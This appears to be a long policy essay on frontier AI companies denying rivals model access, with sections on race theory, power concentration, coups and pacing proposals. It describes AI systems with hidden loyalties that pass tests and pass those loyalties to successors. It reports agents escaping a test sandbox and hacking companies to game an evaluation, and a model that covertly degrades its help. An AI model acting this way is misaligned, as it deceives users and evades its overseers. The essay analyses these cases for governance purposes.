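| Three under a common speed rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and describes them as illustrative, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their size. They still support the claim that fewer developers at the frontier means less danger. But denial may not reduce the number of developers, since a company that loses access to Claude is slower but still in the race.

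A lead also encourages less caution here than in the 2013 model. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three when all three are level. With those chances in Gan's payoff formula, the leader's proportional gain in expected winnings from arriving another month earlier is only about a sixth smaller than when all three are level, so it still has nearly as much reason to hurry.

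Gan also finds that if every company did the opposite of denial and published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, each would bear the full danger of its own research, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is an ideal case, since real companies publish late and keep some research private. Their findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. That omission is decisive for someone whose main worry is China. But the result does challenge denial for someone worried about three American companies racing each other, because secrecy between them sustains the competition that makes them hurry.

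*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the clearest support for the idea of using a lead to pause. It models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster, which tends to grow with the gap. In what the paper calls the pacing strategy, the follower always races. The leader moves ahead by a distance it chooses, then stops until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up.

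Denial would lengthen that stop. Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and its rival would need six months to catch up with the leader's model but eight without it. Withholding the model would let the leader stop completely for eight months, rather than six, before the rival drew level. But the leader's willingness to stop depends on the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can be sustained when the risk of disaster is low, either racing or pacing when it is intermediate, and only pacing when it is high. A leader that believes its own models are fairly safe would therefore keep developing them, even with the extra two months. And a company that stops after its models have outpaced safety knowledge still faces the risk from those models.

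Later work also changes the finding that ignorance is safer. In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, gave luck a role, so a small advantage only improves the odds. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, except where small advantages nearly decide the race, because competitors sometimes discover that they are far apart and compete less. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that hiding new capabilities for longer makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that breaks away can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. These results favor a public model with a filter over one the developer keeps private. Rivals could test most of what Fable 5 can do, even though it would not help them with pretraining.

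The most awkward result for defenders of denial comes from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which studies two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, tends to wait. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind will deploy an unsafe version because it can't win any other way, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Widening the gap can therefore increase the risk from this kind of rival, though it helps against a moderate or distant one. Denial that sets a hostile rival back two months may leave it at the distance where it is most tempted to deploy an unsafe version.

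### Whether denial alarms rivals into racing

A developer that loses access to the best model learns that the leader means to stay ahead, and it may respond by racing harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a general version of this objection about countries. It argues that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, so racing may not serve even the racer's own interest. It is replying to advocates of racing, who see a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to race whatever the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably promote secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

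Defenders can answer that rivals are already going as fast as they can. Anthropic points out that Beijing began its big semiconductor programs years before the export controls, and that Chinese laboratories are still short of computing power. Even an alarmed laboratory cannot speed up much without enough chips.

This answer is convincing for the large American companies, which had strong commercial reasons to race before Anthropic filtered anything. It is less convincing for China. Lawfare argues that China is not racing at full speed, because Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which are better than the domestic ones available to them, to build demand for Chinese chips. If that is right, China could speed up, and alarm might give it a reason to. The same episode also suggests that Beijing already expects the United States to cut it off. If so, one more refusal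 would not come as much of a shock.

Alarm could also make a rival careless. A company short of chips can still skip safety tests, and skipping them may even free some chips for research. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The players' taste for risk could not explain the unsafe choices alone. Fear of falling behind, early momentum and the opponent's behavior also helped to drive them. This is modest evidence, because volunteers in an idealized game are very different from a laboratory's managers, but it agrees with the result about hostile states that are close behind.

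The 2013 formula gives a rough test of when the rival's alarm cancels the benefit of denial. The leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, so denial helps only if it widens the gap by a larger proportion than it raises the enmity. If a refusal widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.24 but raises enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.33 to 0.30 and the race becomes slightly more dangerous. Denial sets a near-equal rival back so little that it would not take much resentment to undo the gain.

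A leader could also trade access for concessions. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Anthropic's filter offers rivals no such trade, since a laboratory that adopted much stronger safeguards would still get the same refusal.

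## The case that denial concentrates power and closes research

Critics of denial can accept that it extends the leading company's lead and still oppose it, because the company gains power over everyone it refuses as well as time for safety work. A filter like the one on Fable 5 contributes directly to some forms of that power. The more extreme forms would require a far more capable AI and usually illegal acts.

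### How a refusal shifts power

A developer that sells its best model to everyone gives competitors roughly the same AI help as its own staff. If it stops selling, only its own staff keep the full benefit. In the earlier example, a project takes six months with the best model and eight with the best substitute. In two years, the leader could finish four such projects one after another, while a rival with equally good people and chips finished three. If the leader had sold the rival its model, both would have finished four. The gap grows by one project every two years, even if being ahead does not speed up the leader's later projects.

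A refusal does little harm to the large American companies, but startups, universities and most open-weight developers depend on what those companies sell. If OpenAI and Google copied Anthropic's filter, a small group of companies would likely stay roughly level with each other while everyone else fell behind. OpenAI and Google would not have to change their contracts much, since both already restrict customers who want to build competing models.

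Companies also gain power when researchers depend on their models. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski warned of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do advanced work only if a few private companies let them, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay published a few weeks after the release of Fable 5. A laboratory that has built its tools and habits around one model can lose access overnight if the company changes its policy. Even if the company never cuts anyone off, researchers who fear losing access have a reason to avoid work it might dislike. Competition protects most customers, since a programmer whom Anthropic turns away can go to OpenAI. It offers less protection to someone who wants to train a frontier model, because all the leading suppliers discourage that use.

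Denial can also hide what the leader's models can do. Even the limited release of Mythos in April 2026 left its abilities hard to check. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) calls the announcement "obviously self-serving" and notes that few people could verify Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking ability. Outsiders would have even less evidence about a model kept entirely internal.

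A topic filter hides much less, since anyone could test most of what Fable 5 can do. But it hides how good the model is at frontier AI research, one of the abilities that matter most for the balance of power. An outsider who asks the public version to build a pretraining pipeline measures Opus 4.8 instead. Only Anthropic and anyone it exempts can test the stronger model on that kind of work.

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, two academics, Asawa and Gonzalez, argue that regulation will fail if almost everyone who understands frontier models works for the companies that the rules are meant to restrain. They think outside evaluations help only a little, because the company still chooses the evaluators, sets the scope, and decides how much to publish. Denial probably worsens the shortage of independent experts, since a professor without the best tools has one more reason to leave for industry.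 But it is a minor cause, and Asawa and Gonzalez mostly blame universities' lack of resources, which began long before developers started filtering models.

### AI-enabled coups

Anyone who wants to seize or keep control of a country today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and those people could refuse. The Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check by doing their work. A tiny group, or one person, could then take over even an established democracy.

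They describe three routes, which they call singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

In the singular loyalties scenario, a head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. A company that refuses to help its rivals contributes almost nothing to this, because someone still has to give the AI systems weapons and official powers, and legislatures and courts have to allow it. Denial could matter slightly through procurement. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and if denial weakens those rivals, governments will have fewer good suppliers to choose from.

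The people who run an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which seem to serve their customers but will later act for the builders. A fleet of military robots with such loyalties might pass every security test and then take part in a coup. The danger grows once AI does most AI research, because a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to the successor it helps build.

Denial makes such a plot a little harder to discover. Fewer outsiders would have a comparable model or experience training one, so fewer would know what to look for. But the plot requires insiders who are willing to betray their customers and able to hide it from colleagues and auditors, and refusing access to rivals does not make insiders willing or able to do this.

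Exclusive access is the route to a coup that is closest to denial. In this scenario, only a few people can use AI that surpasses humans at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers, and they use it to build up their power until they can stage a coup. A company that keeps its best model from everyone else takes a step in this direction, but two large gaps remain between that step and the scenario.

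The AI-research filter withholds help with building models, whereas a coup would require a monopoly on skills useful in a conflict. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter comes closer to creating such a monopoly, because it reserves the model's full hacking ability for the company and its vetted partners. Few of the critics in June objected to that filter. The AI-research filter matters more indirectly, by slowing others who might develop the same abilities and end the monopoly.

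The other gap is scale. Exclusive access is dangerous when one group's AI is so far ahead that nobody can resist it. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is far smaller. Something would first have to turn an ordinary lead into an overwhelming one, and the main candidate is a software intelligence explosion.

The report recommends that AI projects share their frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, so that no small group has exclusive access. This counts against keeping the best model entirely internal. It counts less against denying competitors access, because the stakeholders could be auditors, legislators and several government agencies, and a developer could refuse every rival laboratory while still following much of the advice.

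The same loss of human cooperation could happen inside an AI company. An executive who wants something improper done today has to get it past engineers, who can argue, resign or talk to a journalist. An executive with thousands of obedient agents needs far fewer engineers. This would happen even if the company sold its model to everyone, because the cause is the company's own automation. Denial adds to the problem by reducing the number of people outside the company who work at the frontier, the outsiders most likely to notice that something is wrong.

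The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives Davidson's estimate of about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. This is one researcher's judgment, and it covers all three routes. If exclusive access accounts for a third of that risk, and routine denial by AI companies makes that route a fifth more likely, denial would add about 0.7 percentage points. Those fractions are invented, but they show why someone could take AI-enabled coups very seriously and still consider denial a small part of the problem. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion soon would use much larger fractions.

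### The critics of June 2026

Most of the people who protested against the Fable 5 restriction were worried about more immediate problems than coups. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote that he could no longer rely on the best model in the world for his own work because he would not know when it was holding back. He called a model that quietly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned AI". He also worried about the precedent, since a company that can do this could later have a model manipulate a workplace whose activities the company considers unsafe. He added that Anthropic had not engaged in such manipulation.

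Lambert also argued that Anthropic's approach was inconsistent. He found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but defensible, because they notified users of what was happening. He asked why frontier AI training did not have the same sort of classifier if Anthropic really considered it a comparable danger. He concluded that the company had mixed reasonable safety policies with "market entrenchment tactics".

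Anthropic adopted such a classifier within days. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair trust. The reversal weakened his entrenchment argument, which rested on the difference between the filters. But biologists and security teams can still apply for looser filters, while AI researchers have no such program, which is at least compatible with Lambert's suspicion.

Lastly, he doubts that a technology this powerful can stay under one private company's control, and expects governments either to take control themselves or to want it open. He had in mind Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department earlier in the year. The export-control order on Fable 5, three days after he wrote, fits his prediction fairly well, although the government gave up that control after 18 days.

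Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, as writing that the policy of "secret sabotage" massively "raises the status of the argument" that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Ball's point holds even if Anthropic was sincere. Most people cannot check whether a model is dangerous, so they look at whether the company warning them profits from the warning. If one safety measure handicaps competitors and is hidden from users, people have a reason to doubt the others. Researchers with no stake in Anthropic then find it harder to be taken seriously.

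This harm is real but hard to measure. Asawa and Gonzalez think the conflict of interest can never fully go away, whatever a company's motives, because the companies that know the most about the dangers would also gain from rules that limit competition. But two days after Ball's comment, officials considered Fable 5 dangerous enough to restrict, so they did not treat its risks as hype.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, made a broader complaint. According to Goldman, he had been predicting this development for eight months and thinks that concentrating such capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity on balance. He gave the example of a researcher using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease whose model turns stupid when the work reaches the AI part. This is probably too harsh on the filter, since a medical researcher adapting a small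 model should seldom trigger it. But his wider point doesn't depend on how well the filter works, because a company that can withhold help with one field of science can do the same with others.

Transformer argued that, whatever the motive, deciding who gets access to frontier models is "a new form of power", and that it is deeply uncomfortable for a private company to hold so much of it. Konwinski likewise wrote that the problem was less that Anthropic had made a bad decision than that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

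This objection is stronger than any claim about Anthropic's motives, because good intentions would not answer it. Companies normally choose their customers with little objection, but Anthropic's choice could affect which laboratories remain able to build the most important technology of the period, and the people affected can't vote on the decision or appeal it.

Someone has to decide who can use a model for AI research. Transformer admitted that a government forcing a company to sell to its competitors would have downsides too. Publishing a model's weights doesn't avoid the problem, because a laboratory that releases a powerful open-weight model decides for everyone that the capability will be available, and nobody can undo that. Critics who object to one company closing a model on its own authority should also be somewhat uneasy about another company opening one the same way.

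### Openness as a way to find errors

Konwinski argues for wide access on safety grounds. He takes the catastrophic risks of AI seriously and concludes that more of the best researchers should be working on them. "Safety is error correction", he writes. Medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. In AI, by contrast, the universities that produced many of the founding ideas can barely use the systems built on them.

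He also draws on the history of the internet. Telecommunications and computing companies had strong incentives to keep it closed. It stayed open because of choices made by people such as Vint Cerf, who helped design protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee, who made the web something anyone could build on. Modern software was built on the open internet, which also produced much of the text that AI companies use for training. Advocates of openness often argue from fairness too, noting that Anthropic built its business on the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, which Google's researchers published in 2017.

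These examples support some kinds of openness better than others. The aviation industry is good at learning from accidents because investigators publish their findings, but nobody may build an airliner and carry passengers in it without approval. This is a reason for companies to share their failures, but not to let every competitor use their best tools. The internet shows how much people can build on open foundations, but its designers assumed that users could be trusted, and engineers have spent decades adding security to protocols that lacked it.

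The June episode is a small example of error correction, since outsiders got Anthropic to drop a bad policy. They needed Anthropic to disclose the policy, but not Fable 5's help in building a frontier model. Finding a flaw in Fable 5's training would be harder, and researchers would probably need strong tools of their own to do it.

Konwinski proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models, and funding from governments, philanthropists and companies. He does not want openness regardless of the consequences. He concedes that a commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes having less money would push it toward ideas those companies overlook.

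### Bostrom on openness

Transformer quoted Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, as saying that the belief in open science was heading for conflict with the belief that AI is about to accelerate enormously. He had friends who held both beliefs and were starting to notice the conflict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had examined it in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*.

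Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He assessed it against the control problem, which is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever gains power from AI uses it for the common good.

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and it becomes less likely that one of them can control the future. Bostrom counts this in favor of openness. But openness also makes the race closer. Suppose a developer has a working AI and needs six more months to build and test its controls. In a close race, it must either skip that work or lose the lead to someone less careful. It faces a similar choice if the safe version of its AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more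 likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

The best reply to Konwinski's argument about error correction is that the developer still has to stop and fix a flaw after it is found. More people looking may find the flaw sooner, but stopping to fix it means losing ground to a close competitor.

Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would keep each other in check. Systems built from the same published code may share the same flaw. Even if they don't, competition among AIs need not benefit people, just as competition among early humans did little for the other human species alive at the time.

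Bostrom did see value in outside participation. Developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, on which they get regular, objective feedback. Outsiders are therefore likely to help safety research more than capability research, and they may also care more about the public good. Bostrom allowed an exception for an unusually altruistic and careful group, which could lose focus by letting in less conscientious people. Anthropic might well think it is such a group, but others have no good way to confirm that, and a group that wrongly believes it is exceptional has the greatest need for outside criticism.

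Bostrom concluded that openness could strengthen or weaken established powers, depending on whether hardware or software was the bottleneck. If algorithms are shared, success depends more on chips, which governments and rich companies can buy. Secrecy could let a lucky discovery put a small group ahead, but it also favors large teams, which can make all the necessary discoveries themselves. The companies that deny access today have plenty of both hardware and software, so denial probably strengthens them whichever is the bottleneck.

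One compromise is to be open early and close later, when the race becomes dangerous. Anthropic did this up to a point, selling research help for years and beginning to restrict it when models became good enough to speed up their own development. But Bostrom pointed out that a developer that can close whenever it likes cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. That promise was one of the best reasons for openness, because competitors who believed they would share in the benefits even if they lost would have less reason to put speed before safety.

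Bostrom's tentative conclusion was that, for someone trying to minimize existential risk, a closer race is bad on balance, even though it makes monopoly less likely. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now has more reason to favor openness, because it may bring life-saving technology sooner. He also treated different kinds of openness separately, which is useful here because different forms of denial close different things:

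| Kind of openness | Bostrom's assessment | Effect of a filter on AI research | Effect of keeping the model internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good early, risky late in a close race | Rivals lose help with frontier research | Rivals lose all help from the model |
| Safety techniques | Good, if little else leaks | Outsiders may lose help with safety work close to training | Outsiders cannot test safeguards without permission |
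| Capabilities | Mixed: better oversight, perhaps a closer race | Outsiders cannot measure frontier research ability | Outsiders depend on the company's account |
| Goals and governance | Generally welcome | None | None directly |

Bostrom was writing before AI models could do much research, and selling access differs from publishing code because a customer gets the model's labor without learning how the developer built it. But selling access and publishing code both bring competitors closer together, so his argument about losing the chance to pause applies to each. His reasoning, like some of the later models of AI races, favors a filter on AI research over keeping the model internal.

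### Wide access and the distance from a refusal to a seizure of power

Defenders of denial reply that wide access also spreads dangerous capabilities. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against. If many independent groups could make it, someone would eventually release it, by accident or on purpose. Asawa and Gonzalez, who want power spread more widely, accept a version of this argument. They write that nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on an open-weight model after its release, and that weaker open models would be safer but would leave power with the leading companies.

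That reply works better against publishing the weights of Fable 5 than against removing its AI-research filter, because Anthropic could help a customer with distributed training and still refuse to help the same customer with a pathogen. The danger from removing the filter is less direct. A rival could use the help to train its own powerful model, then sell or publish it without safeguards. Only an organization with a great many chips could do this, so the reply gives little reason to refuse a professor with a small cluster. But exempting the professor by deciding which laboratories deserve help would give Anthropic even more of the power that Transformer and Konwinski object to.

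Defenders can also argue that refusing a customer is far from seizing power. In June, Anthropic had the most capable public model, yet it obeyed the government's order and gave way to protests about its hidden safeguard. It would not have needed to do either if nobody could contest its power.

But Anthropic had particular reasons to listen. As Goldman notes, it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release, and a company preparing to do that needs goodwill from customers, investors and regulators. It would need customers much less if using its models in-house became more profitable than selling them, and it would need employees less if AI agents did their work. Denial becomes more worrying as the company depends less on customers and employees, even if the filter never changes.

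The defenders also answer an accusation that most of the June critics did not make, that Anthropic was planning a coup. Lambert, Ball and Konwinski made the smaller objection that a private company had already decided which research its customers could do with the best model on sale.

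## The case for limits that bind the leader too

On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, the machine learning researcher Jeremy Howard proposed what he called an easy way to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, Howard wrote that Anthropic had "chosen the opposite of the safe path" by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to.

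Howard wants AI research opened to as many people as possible, not slowed down. He offered the rule as a test of consistency, under which a company that has the best model and says AI should slow down ought to start with itself. Transformer quoted a blunter version from the X user bayeslord, who wrote that the companies "meant pause your AI research".

Anthropic can pass part of this test. A company can consistently restrict its rivals and not itself if it sincerely thinks its safeguards are better than theirs. But Anthropic also worried about speeding up AI development in general, and its own use of Fable matters to that concern at least as much as anyone else's.

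### Whether the frontier would stand still

Howard claimed that under his rule the frontier would not advance, "by definition". That would follow only if the leader could not make progress without its best model and nobody else could overtake it.

Suppose the leader is three months of progress ahead of the second laboratory, where a month of progress is what either can do in a month with the best model other than the leader's. The leader's model makes a laboratory a third faster, as in the earlier example of marginal uplift. If that advantage stays the same as the models improve, the position after nine months depends on who can use the best model:

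| Who may use the best model for frontier research | Progress of the frontier | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Both laboratories | 12 months | 3 months |
| Only the leader (denial) | 12 months | 6 months |
| Only the second laboratory (Howard's rule) | 9 months | None |
| Only the second laboratory, while the leader does no frontier research at all | 4.5 months | Almost none |

Under the rule as Howard wrote it, the leader keeps working with its older models or a competitor's, so the frontier still advances at three-quarters of the speed.

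The frontier stops advancing only under the stricter rule in the last row, and only for two and a quarter months, until the second laboratory catches up. When the second laboratory takes the lead, it has to stop, and the first starts again. If they keep overtaking each other by small steps, each works half the time and the frontier advances at half speed. With five equally advanced laboratories, four would be working at any moment, and the frontier would advance at four-fifths of its full speed.

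So the claim is wrong, but Howard has a point about the direction of the effect. In this example, denial does not slow the frontier. His rule does, but it also eliminates the whole lead. That leaves no spare time for a pause, and most of the race models predict less caution when competitors are close. The rule also gives careless laboratories the help that Anthropic wanted to keep from them.

### The leader's reasons to release a model

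Under Howard's rule, each release would put the leader at a disadvantage by giving competitors a research tool that the leader could not use itself. The leader could most easily avoid this by keeping the model internal. Public rankings cover public models, so a company could use an unreleased model for research while selling one that ranked second. It could also deliberately make the public version slightly worse.

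To prevent this, the rule would have to cover unreleased models, and someone would have to force the leader to sell them. The leader might then doubt that the best model was worth paying for, since it would still earn money from customers but the research benefit would go to everyone else. That doubt might slow the frontier more than the rule itself. Gan's model gives some support to this idea, because companies that cannot get ahead have less reason to hurry. But a slowdown would seem to work against Howard's goal of more research.

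"Top-ranked" is also ambiguous when one model is best at mathematics and another at programming. A rule that did not depend on rank would avoid this problem. The closest proposal is a deployment lag, which *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines as having to do AI research with models that are some number of months old. An internal-only lag restricts developers' in-house use, while a uniform lag also covers outside users. No developer gains by ranking second, because a lag applies to every developer's own models.

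### The July letter

In July, staff at the leading AI companies took up their critics' idea of slowing the leaders. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatories, all of whom worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Amodei and came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller laboratories. By the next day there were more than 1,200 signatories, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

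The timing probably helped, since OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to score better on an evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

The letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter therefore restricts nobody yet. It sets no capability level at which a slowdown should begin and leaves the leader's advantage unchanged. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, but its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee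 Open Letter*, also placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

Mowshowitz defends preparing early because companies and governments will have to cooperate to slow development, and if they wait until a slowdown is needed, they may fail or have to use much worse methods. This is a good reason to build the tools, but a company can sincerely sign such a letter and keep racing until someone else decides it is time to slow down.

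### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI backed him within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

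Part 2, published on 30 November, contains the proposal closest to Howard's. Amodei wants a law under which a company that has trained a much more capable model must wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted by Lifland), and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei does not want to forbid the mundane jobs for which AI companies have long used models, such as writing code to filter training data. He wants to stop well short of models that build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding.

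The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would also have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and submit to testing by the government or licensed outsiders. In June, Anthropic had asked for legal authority to block the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. By November, Amodei said explicitly that the government should also be able to block internal training and use, under a defined procedure. Covering internal use matters because that is where the leader gains most from denying AI to rivals.

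The weak spot is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities", which determines when a wait begins. A developer could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none qualifies. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each new model with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up and eventually trigger a new wait.

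Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and has moved or is moving well over 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

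### How much time the wait would buy

Amodei's waiting period would buy much less than the extra year or two he hopes for:

| Measure | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, as proposed for the law | 3.5 to 5 months until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| 60 days | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 14 days, as adopted by Anthropic | 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
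| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |

For the first estimate, Lifland generously assumed that the law would be in force by January 2027 and would require a wait after every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) broadly agree with Lifland in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they used the same AI Futures Project model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

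A 60-day wait can delay research by more than 60 days in total because each new generation of models triggers another wait. But during each wait, researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Delaying pretraining slows research even less, because all the other research continues.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day pledge almost insultingly small. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the takeoff of self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

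A common wait also leaves the leader's advantage almost intact. Suppose a rival will match the leader's new model three months after it is finished. With no wait, the leader has three months as the only one able to use a model that good for research. If both must wait 60 days, both start 60 days later, and the leader still has its three months. Anthropic's unilateral wait shortens that period by two weeks, but the rival gets no help from the model, and the filter on Fable 5 has no end date.

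Anthropic has also voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. There are good safety reasons for the pause after a year of break-ins by AI agents, but it may even increase the asymmetry. Once the 14 days are over, Anthropic can use an unreleased model for AI research while outsiders cannot use it for anything.

### An international body

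Earlier, in May 2026, OpenAI supported a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In June, the week of the Fable release, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post that such an organization should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes the post.

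In principle, this would restrict the leader more fairly than a rule made by the leader, because the body could cover every frontier developer in its member countries, whichever of them had the best model. But OpenAI did not specify which capabilities would trigger a slowdown or how the body would compel a company or a state to comply. Without those details, nobody can say how much of its lead the leader would keep. In a later policy plan, OpenAI promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and to push for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

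The week before OpenAI's post, Anthropic had suggested a similar mechanism, loosely modeled on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It wanted the leading laboratories to take part and to be able to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" and believed Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Amodei's decision in November to delay a training run without a treaty is slight evidence against this view, but the delay was a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than the treaty might be.

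### Calls to stop

Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop the car. Lifland also favors a pause.

Under a pause that applied to everyone, the leader would still have the best model and could go on selling it, but it could no longer use that model to build a better one. That ability is the part of its advantage that worries people most. A ban on large training runs alone might not be enough to prevent further progress, since researchers could keep finding better methods and use them all at once when the ban ended, which is a reason to stop the research as well as the training.

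Short of a pause, governments could cap the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. Lifland prefers this to Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, partly because the science of risk assessment is still too poor to settle disputes about what is safe. Computing power is easier to measure, although someone has to decide which experiments count as capability research. A percentage cap also favors the company with the most chips, because the same percentage gives it more computing power for capability research.

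elifland and romeo think that caps are about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a lag has more effect in the long run.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He meant that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had already argued in September that companies worried about the pace were free to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline them. Sacks also told CBS News that fears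 about AI were "becoming a panic".

His charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A rich company can afford mandatory testing by licensed evaluators more easily than a new one can, and the companies already at the frontier would probably help write the tests. Limiting the plan to frontier companies protects small startups but not a company about to join the leaders. A waiting period is a poor tool for keeping others out, because it most hurts whichever company has the best new model.

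Amodei also rejects some of what a company seeking protection would want. He thinks federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and adds that liability alone is not enough, because a company has little reason to spend enough on preventing an unlikely disaster that would be too large for it ever to pay for.

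Sacks's suggestion that companies slow down alone is harder to answer. In 2026, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind both said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down unilaterally, according to Semafor. Six months later, Anthropic did slow down unilaterally, though only slightly. The company with the best model can do this more easily than the others, especially if it is also denying them the model. A leader that asks for common limits could therefore show that it is serious by first accepting a longer wait itself.

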